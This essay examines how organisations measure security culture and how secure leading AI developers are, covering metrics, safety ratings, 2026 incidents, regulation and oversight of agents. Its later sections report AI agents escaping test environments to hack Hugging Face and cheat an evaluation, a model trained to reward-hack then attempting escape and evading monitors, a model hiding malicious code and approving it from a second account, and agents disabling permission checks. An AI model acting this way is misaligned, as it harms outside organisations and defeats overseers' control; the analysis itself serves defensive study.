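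People behave better when somebody is watching, and managers may offer their most agreeable staff for interview. Findings are more reliable if the assessor chooses whom to interview, stays long enough for people to return to their usual behaviour, and has a colleague interpret the notes separately. Even so, two competent assessors may disagree, and interviews with thirty people can't show how common a problem is in an organisation of three thousand.

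An organisation also has to decide whether insiders or outsiders should assess its culture. Insiders know where to look, but they may play down findings that embarrass their colleagues. *Can a company really measure its own Safety Culture* (Perry, 2016) discusses this problem using the consultancy DNV GL's assessment of itself, which combined a company-wide survey with interviews, accident data and a review of its management system. The case for outside assessors is good, although DNV GL has a commercial interest in it because it sells such assessments. An outsider whom the company hires and pays has some of the same incentives as the pollution auditors in Gujarat.

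British organisations can get some of this help from the government. The National Protective Security Authority, which advises on physical and personnel security, offers a staff survey called SeCuRE for assessing security culture. The NCSC published six culture principles in 2025. They include enough trust that people report mistakes, leaders who take responsibility for the example they set, and rules that staff can find and understand. An assessor could turn each principle into interview questions, but a company could just as easily treat the principles as a checklist.

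### Records of what people did

*Individual and Contextual Variables of Cyber Security Behaviour* (De Bruin, 2022) criticises security research for relying on people's awareness and intentions instead of what they do. Companies already keep records of behaviour that could fill this gap. These records also have weaknesses, because staff can change the numbers without changing their habits.

*Time to patch*, or how quickly a team installs security updates, is some evidence of how much the team cares about dull but important work. However, the figure depends on whether it includes updates that haven't been installed yet. Suppose a team patches 90 servers in three days each and has left another ten unpatched for a year. The average is three days if the company counts only completed updates, but 39 days so far if it includes the ten that are still waiting. A team can also improve its figure by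 rating a flaw as less serious, so that the deadline doesn't apply, or by obtaining an exception.

An organisation can measure how long its approved exceptions have been in force. An exception is formal permission to break a rule for a while, such as letting one person approve access to the weights while engineers replace the approval system. The age of exceptions is more informative than their number, because an organisation with none may have staff who break rules without asking. If a two-week exception is still in force after two years, either managers keep renewing it or nobody is reviewing it. A list of overdue work sorted by age would also have put Microsoft's 2016 signing key near the top. Staff can make an old exception look new by closing it and opening an identical one, so the organisation should record when the weakness began, not when somebody last filled in the form.

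An organisation can count the incidents that staff report themselves. An engineer who copies the model weights to the wrong server and reports it at once is trusting the company to react fairly. More reports can therefore indicate a better culture, but they can also mean that people are making more mistakes. Suppose that reports rise from 20 to 40 in a year. Staff may have made 100 mistakes in both years and become twice as willing to report them, or they may have made 200 in the second year and been no more willing to report them than before.

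To tell whether a rise in reports means more mistakes or more willingness to report them, an organisation needs a second source of data. Suppose a search of the computer logs finds 30 misplaced copies of sensitive files, and staff had already reported 12 of them. Staff therefore report about 40% of such mistakes. If the same search finds 60 copies the next year, and staff had reported 24, the reporting rate is unchanged but the number of mistakes has doubled.

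The share of incidents that staff report can also mislead. If staff report 10 incidents and the security team discovers another 30, the share is 25%. If the team then searches less and discovers only 15, the share rises to 40%. A manager whose bonus depended on the share would have a reason to let the team search less.

*Reports of simulated attacks.* If one person quickly reports a phishing email, the security team can delete it from everybody's inbox. If an attacker emails 20 people and each has a 5% chance of reporting the email, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them will. If each has a 15% chance, this rises to 96%. That gain is much bigger than the reduction in clicks from the phishing lessons at UC San Diego Health.

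A company can improve its reporting figures by sending phishing tests that are obviously fake. If it rewards people for reporting, they may start reporting newsletters too, which makes the real attacks harder to find, so it should also count false alarms. Warning the whole office about a test can look like cheating and spoils the results, but it is welcome because the same warning might save the company in a real attack.

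A company could record every security warning that staff raise before a launch, who made the decision, and what happened to the problem. This measure comes closest to the choices where culture probably matters most. If no warning ever delays a launch, teams may be fixing problems early, or managers may be overruling every warning. A record of what happened to each problem would help distinguish these cases, which a count of delays can't do.

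The easiest way to manipulate this record is to keep warnings out of it by discussing them only informally. Managers can also plan a two-week delay before they announce the launch date, then grant it later as if it were a concession. An outside assessor could counter both tricks by picking ten launches at random and asking the engineers privately what had worried them.

### What outsiders can see of AI companies

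None of these records is public for the leading AI developers, so people who rate the companies have much less to work with. The best-known rating is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology. Experts grade the companies on the institute's behalf.

The Summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index graded nine companies. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. According to the article, the scores don't certify how safely individual models perform in use.

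The AI Safety Index doesn't measure security culture. It grades companies in six categories, from how they assess risks to how openly they share information, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*. The grades rely on public data and information from the companies. Only five of the eight companies returned the survey for the previous edition, Fortune (2025) reported.

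So a grade partly measures how much a company publishes. If two companies treat security identically, the one that describes its procedures in more detail will probably get the better grade. Rewarding disclosure is reasonable if the aim is to encourage openness, but a company could also improve its grade by publishing a policy that its engineers ignore.

Between the two editions, Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Cultures don't usually change that fast, so changes in testing, policies or disclosure are more likely to explain the shifts.

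SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates how well AI companies manage risk. Its ratings cover culture, including the example leaders set and whether staff can speak up. In the July 2025 ratings, Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 35%. But the raters depend heavily on what companies publish, and one would expect companies to promise to welcome criticism whether or not they do.

Outsiders learn more when a company publicly does something embarrassing or against its own interests. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. Anyone can compare the old text with the new. Such a change is evidence of leaders' priorities, although a company may also drop a promise because it was badly written. It reveals little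 about whether tired engineers read access requests.

Resignations and whistleblowing are harder to interpret. A company may have no public whistleblowers because it listens to its staff, or because its staff are afraid of losing their shares.

The useful evidence has to come from inside the company. It could give an assessor the spread of survey answers in each team, the age of its oldest security exceptions, the reporting rate checked against its logs, and the history of ten warnings chosen by the assessor. The company would be unwise to publish most of this in full, because a list of old exceptions would show attackers how to get in. The assessor could instead publish a judgement and keep the details private. That judgement would be much more informative than a grade based on documents, if the assessor didn't depend on the company for future work.

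### How a culture score becomes a checklist

Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues warn that a high rung on the ladder can become a "check in the box". Suppose, for example, that a company gives every manager the target of having 80% of staff agree that security comes first. Before the next survey, managers remind their teams how much the company cares about security, and the training department covers the topics in the questionnaire. The score reaches 83% and an auditor records a strong security culture, although nobody has deleted the old copy of the weights.

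A legal duty to have a good culture can have the same effect. Norway has required its oil industry to promote a sound health, safety and environment culture since 2001, three years before the Snorre blowout. *HSE and culture*, a guide from the petroleum regulator Havtil, lists sources a company can use to understand its own culture. *Culture as a tool and stumbling block for learning* (2015) examined how investigators used the idea of culture after accidents. When they blamed a "poor culture" for widespread rule-breaking, they risked ending the search for causes too early, and companies may have responded by enforcing compliance more strictly. The EU's code of practice for advanced AI, under which developers are asked to promote a healthy risk culture, could produce a similar response.

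Companies can avoid some of this by not tying managers' pay to survey scores, and by treating a low score as a reason to ask questions rather than as a grade. They could also write down before each survey which results would lead them to change something. Even well-meant changes can go wrong. Norway's rail administration had put significant effort into acting on assessors' findings by the time they returned in 2011, but Rolfsen suggests that its improvement measures suffered from the same organisational weaknesses they were supposed to fix.

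## How secure are AI developers, and what must they show?

The leading AI developers can probably keep criminals away from their model weights, but not a determined government. The evidence they have agreed to show outsiders mostly concerns whether they follow security procedures, and it reveals little about whether a government could break in. AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, also do much of the developers' work. Security practices that rely on people's habits may not work well for these agents.

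### At or just below SL3

In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both at or just below SL3, the level at which a developer can stop criminal syndicates and insiders. The newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said neither was fully at SL3. Reuters could not verify the report.

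Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. The objection is reasonable because an outsider can't see whether anyone reads access requests or where old copies of the weights are, but full access could have lowered the ratings as easily as raised them. The ratings are also less precise than they look, since the experts RAND interviewed in 2024 disagreed about how much its SL3 list of controls would stop.

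Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is more convincing, because it admits a weakness that a company has little reason to invent. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is, the company designed its protections to stop criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or governments using newly discovered flaws. Anthropic adds that no other leading developer is secure against those attackers either. That claim is less convincing, because Anthropic has more reason to make it and can't see inside its competitors.

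The risk report lists ten controls, including two-party approval for access to the weights and limits on how fast data can leave. The public version withholds caveats on six of the controls without saying which six, so readers can't fully rely on any of the ten. Publishing the caveats would help attackers, but keeping them secret makes it more important for someone independent to read the full version. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, could have requested an outside review of the company's risk report but had not.

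Developers often keep their weights on computers owned by other companies, and *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that the weights can be no safer than those companies make them. Encryption might weaken that limit, but Anthropic shares the concern and warns in its risk report that it keeps adding computing power from providers whose security varies.

Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, reports that Rosen wants the companies to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and restrict what staff can access. These measures could slow research, so a developer that adopted them alone might fall behind its rivals. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

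### The lapses of 2026

In March a misconfigured publishing system revealed Anthropic's Mythos Preview model before the company meant to announce it, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. Later that month Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. Built In's *What You Can Learn From Anthropic's No Good, Very Bad Week* traces this leak to a packaging error in a routine update.

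In April Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to its models, including Mythos Preview. It contained the problem within 90 minutes of finding out, but the route had been open for several weeks, as The Next Web reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A company that measured only its response time would record 90 minutes and miss the weeks in which a thief could have used the flaw.

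For eleven months, a setting disabled Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons on the same contractors' platforms. The setting also disabled the record of what the filters would have flagged, so anyone who checked that record for dangerous requests would have found none.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* treats the spring's lapses as signs of a low standard of security. They are some evidence of careless habits, but a company that mishandles an announcement could still guard its weights well. Nobody is known to have taken weights in any of these lapses. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic also disclosed many failures it could have kept quiet. Ranking developers by their known lapses would penalize this openness.

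The most serious incidents of the summer involved AI models attacking other organisations during tests. In July OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. OpenAI's own technical report shows that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the preceding weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

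OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, and it found three incidents in which Claude models had got into real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them partly to an outside evaluator mistakenly leaving a test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on this one setting when it needed several layers of defence.

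If each incident took place in a single run, someone who read 1,000 of the transcripts at random would have had about a 2% chance of seeing any of the incidents. Testing the internet connection would probably have revealed the fault before the first run.

US Rep. Casar complained in a letter that Anthropic had not fully answered whether these three incidents were the only ones. In September, Anthropic reported that a search of about 481 million transcripts had found a fourth. Goryachev, writing on a personal site, concludes that the first review was much too small. But the first review may have covered the transcripts most likely to contain incidents, since a search 3,400 times larger found only one more.

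### What developers have agreed to show

Developers' duties come from a White House agreement, an EU code of practice, California's SB 53 law and the companies' own policies. The table sorts the main duties by the kind of evidence they produce.

| Source | What the developer must show | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | A team to monitor model safety, by 31 December 2026 | Process |
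| White House accord | An outside auditor, hired by 31 December 2026 | Process |
| White House accord | A timetable for technical safety controls, by 31 December 2026 | Process |
| White House accord | Minimum internal standards for those controls, by 31 January 2027 | Process |
| White House accord | A board committee meeting to review compliance, with a target date of 31 January 2027 | Process |
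| EU code | A security goal and measures to meet it | Process |
| EU code | Reports of serious incidents, including theft of weights | Outcome |
| EU code | A healthy risk culture | Culture |
| SB 53 | A published safety framework, covering how the company secures unreleased weights | Process |
| SB 53 | Reports of critical safety incidents | Outcome |
| SB 53 | An anonymous channel for staff to report dangers | Process, in support of culture |
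| Company policies | Security for weights, and in Anthropic's case regular risk reports | Mostly process |

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX accepted the White House deadlines. The pledges are voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. A company could comply by signing a contract on 31 December that leaves the start date open.

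The auditors could still be useful if they attacked the companies' systems or watched staff at work instead of reading policies. But the published deadlines don't specify what an auditor must test, or who chooses and pays the auditor. If each company chooses and pays its own, the auditors will have the same incentives as those in Gujarat before the experiment. If the accusations against Delve are true, some customers of the compliance industry have already received reports that nobody properly verified.

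Developers can use the EU code to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Unusually, the code covers culture directly. Its signs of a healthy risk culture include leaders who explain the company's safety framework to staff, freedom to challenge decisions, anonymous surveys in which staff say they feel comfortable raising concerns, and internal reports that lead to action.

Action on internal reports is the most useful of these signs, because it can't be faked with flattering survey answers. Written policies are easier to copy. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for a hypothetical developer from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has a section headed "Promotion of a healthy risk culture". It could help a company that wants such a culture get started, but a company that only wants the paperwork could use it just as easily.

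SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. This turns a company's own promises into legal duties, much as US meat plants must follow plans they wrote themselves. It also rewards vague promises, which are harder to break. The framework duty applies only to companies with yearly revenue above $500 million, so the maximum fine of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2% of revenue.

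Under the California law, theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident if it results in death or injury. If a spy copies the weights and quietly keeps them, the developer may have nothing to report to California, although it would have to report the same theft under the EU code. Both duties depend on the developer noticing the theft, and the most capable thieves are the least likely to be noticed.

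METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that eleven developers' policies covered the security of model weights. These policies are often least specific about models that companies use only internally. OpenAI's framework requires extra safeguards during development for models with "Critical" capabilities, even if the company never releases them. *Closing the AI Security Gap* supports this requirement but argues that the framework gives few details and that some internal models may never undergo the tests that would show they are dangerous.

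AI companies' internal models can be more dangerous than their public ones. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that internal models often run without safeguards and may have had little safety testing (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). A company could therefore publish excellent evidence about its public models and still leave out the models most worth stealing.

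### Lessons from seven compliance regimes

The study of seven US security regimes by Mitch and colleagues identifies four elements that regimes need and that the current arrangements seem to lack: an overseer with authority, money and expertise; clear security requirements; a way to verify compliance; and a way to enforce it. Where one of these was weak, fewer companies complied and security gaps were more common.

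By that test, the White House accord has a serious weakness. A government task force oversees it, but each company writes its own standards and hires its own auditor. The published deadlines include no penalty for missing them.

Mitch and colleagues rate four options for AI. The table below gives their ratings, except that the last column shows the size of the burden instead of how well each option limits it.

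| Option | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces by law | High | High | High |
| Approval required to sell to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

The legally enforced option would include government penetration tests, inspections, quarterly risk reports and whistleblower protection. Regulators could also suspend a company's operations. An industry scheme would have weaker incentives, but Mitch and colleagues think developers might follow rules more sincerely if they had helped write them.

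These ratings are informed guesses. The study's evidence is mainly about whether companies adopt required controls, and Mitch and colleagues acknowledge that they had too little data to show which regimes make companies most secure. A strict law could also be less effective than its rating suggests if the standard behind it were as flawed as the tax publication that Stevens and colleagues examined.

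The weakest option includes government intelligence about attackers, help with vetting staff, and access to the government's penetration testers, all of which would be worth having under any of the other options too. Rosen also wants companies to receive classified threat assessments. Even a developer with an excellent security culture can't easily tell which government is trying to plant an employee.

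### Few companies, fast change and better attackers

There are so few leading developers that it is nearly impossible to learn from their breach rates, but a government could afford to inspect each one closely. Sending its best penetration testers to six companies every quarter would take only 24 tests a year.

The AI industry is small, and its developers also share suppliers. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026) reports that one testing firm, Irregular, ran the environments in separate incidents involving models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Built In reports that the attack on LiteLLM exposed training data from several major AI companies. An auditor who visited only one developer's offices could miss a weakness that several developers share.

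Annual audits also go out of date quickly when a company is changing. If a developer replaces 5% of its systems each month, 46% of what the auditor examined will be gone after a year. In early April 2026 Anthropic concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, because it was adding infrastructure and using more agents, and had built a model that well-resourced attackers would want. An audit report covering the previous year would have described a rather different company.

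Hackers tied to China are suspected of using an AI tool called Artex to breach several US government agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). If those networks are vulnerable, a start-up's probably are too. AI companies have begun hiring from US intelligence agencies to defend themselves, according to Constantin's *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (2026).

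AI may also make RAND's levels harder to interpret. RAND based them on the assumption that governments have skills criminals lack. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes evidence that AI has removed this advantage. If so, a company that was at SL3 in January might not be by December, even if it kept every control in place.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that AI models are also rapidly getting better at attacking systems without human help, and that the UK AI Security Institute has corroborated this. According to the paper, the time between the discovery of a flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to ten hours in 2026. On those figures, a developer that takes a week to fix a newly discovered flaw would have finished months before a confirmed exploit existed in 2022, but would now finish days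 after.

The same ability could change how companies prove they are secure. They rely on evidence of process partly because realistic attacks have been expensive to commission. If an automated attack cost $200, for example, a developer could attack its own network every night for $73,000 a year. According to *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026), participants in a bug-hunting programme have already used Claude to break into ChatGPT. Provided a developer hears about such a break-in before a thief does, it learns more from it than from a long list of completed controls.

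Automated attacks would not replace every other test. They can't show whether an employee would take a bribe, and a network that resists today's model may not resist the next one. But unlike a certificate, they would let a company compare results from month to month.

### Can human habits govern agents?

Claude writes a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic adds to its products and systems (Benzinga, 2026, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*), so a survey of the human staff would not cover the source of most new code. Anthropic also uses its most capable models heavily for coding, agentic work and producing data (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*).

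Security culture works among people partly because they remember past accidents, care what colleagues think and may lose their jobs. An AI agent usually starts a task with only its training, its instructions and any records it can read. A near miss will influence it only if somebody has included the story in one of these.

Training is the closest thing AI agents have to a culture, and researchers can experiment on it in ways they can't with people. Anthropic deliberately trained a model in 80 flawed environments where it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulated tests, the trained model tried to break out of its test environment, attack other systems and get around safety monitoring. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree.

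This is better causal evidence than any survey of safety climate, because the researchers compared the same model before and after they changed its incentives. But Anthropic was studying its own models, another AI system simulated the results of their actions, and the flawed training was much worse than normal. The experiment shows that bad incentives can produce bad habits in agents, but not that good incentives reliably produce good ones.

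Agents can also interpret instructions in ways that few employees would. In the July incidents, Claude had been told it had no internet access when it did, which may have led it to treat real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic now advises evaluators to write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". Agents have also weakened safeguards because they read routine instructions too loosely.

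Rules that depend on independent judgement need particular care when AI models act as approvers. Suppose a cleverly worded request to read the model weights fools any one approver 10% of the time. It would fool two people who judge it independently 1% of the time. Two copies of the same AI model may make the same mistake, so the second approval could add almost no protection.

An agent may supply both approvals itself. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute gave models internet access for a hacking exercise and turned off their normal safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It hid the code inside a genuine bug fix, then approved the change from a second account it controlled. The attempt failed, according to EDRM, but the method resembled the XZ Utils attack, which took the attacker more than two years.

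Managers can reduce some of these risks by treating an agent like a talented new contractor, restricting what it can reach, recording what it does and having someone else check its work. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) quotes security experts who argue that familiar measures like these can largely control AI agents. However, companies can't rely on embarrassment at being caught to deter an agent, as it might deter a contractor.

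### Limits that don't depend on good habits

Instead of relying on good habits, a developer can set technical limits that apply whatever an agent or employee decides. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes a limit on how fast data can leave the computers that store the company's model weights. Because the weights are large, this limit makes them slow to copy out.

Suppose a model's weights take up two terabytes. A thief could copy them in about 27 minutes over a connection of ten gigabits a second. If the company caps outgoing data at one megabyte a second, copying them will take 23 days, which gives the security team much more time to notice. The cap works equally well against a spy, a bribed engineer and an escaped AI agent because it doesn't depend on their cooperation.

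Other limits share this advantage. A computer that runs only approved programs will block a thief's software even if an employee clicks on it. Anthropic also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default and reduced the number of accounts with permanent access to the weights. Like Google's move to Rust, these changes make mistakes harder to commit rather than relying on people to be careful.

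But people choose the limits, and they can choose badly. A cap on outgoing data doesn't stop someone from walking out with a disk, or protect a copy of the weights on a cluster that the cap doesn't cover. Limits can also have flaws. OpenAI's agent escaped its test environment through a previously unknown flaw, according to Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026). Experts told Axios that the summer's incidents came from preventable weaknesses in human-built environments.

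People also have to notice when somebody switches off a limit. One Anthropic employee, whose AI use the company did not monitor, gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks disabled, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out only because the jobs disappeared. It believes the deletion was a mistake but can't confirm this because it has no monitoring record.

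The old instructions were in effect an unreviewed exception to the rules. Anthropic says new controls would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping their permission checks, but at the time of the August report its monitoring still did not cover all staff or all use of sensitive clusters.

Even where monitoring exists, it may cover little of the traffic. Anthropic's monitor examined only 0.2% of some kinds of internal traffic. If it picked exchanges at random, it had a 63% chance of examining at least one in a run of 500, but only a 0.2% chance of catching a destructive command that appeared in a single exchange. Anthropic has since extended its monitoring to most forms of internal agent use.

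Alarms also help only if somebody takes them seriously. OpenAI had warnings before the Hugging Face attack. At Anthropic, automated monitors flagged flawed training environments, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false alarms, so the environments stayed in use longer. The State Department caught the intruders in Microsoft's systems because its team investigated an alert that had been wrong before. Better monitors might help, but so would managers who don't penalise reviewers for delaying a training run over a suspicion that proves unfounded.

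Technical controls cannot replace some decisions about staffing and priorities. In spring 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, paused most new features, and set criteria that each team had to meet before returning to its normal work. It also stopped changing its training environments for about a month and, during that time, flagged problems in more than 10% of them. These are the company's own reports of what it did, so they are process evidence. But the decisions were expensive and came before the July incidents, which makes them better evidence of the company's priorities than a survey score or a slogan.

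The effort still missed the tests that outside evaluators ran. Anthropic now asks those evaluators to verify before every test that the environment has no internet connection, to have the model try to escape under supervision, and to confirm that the task can be solved honestly. This checklist is useful because it is short and meant for the people doing the work. But nobody could add the internet check until someone questioned the assumption that the environment was sealed, which happened at Anthropic only after OpenAI had reported its own failure.
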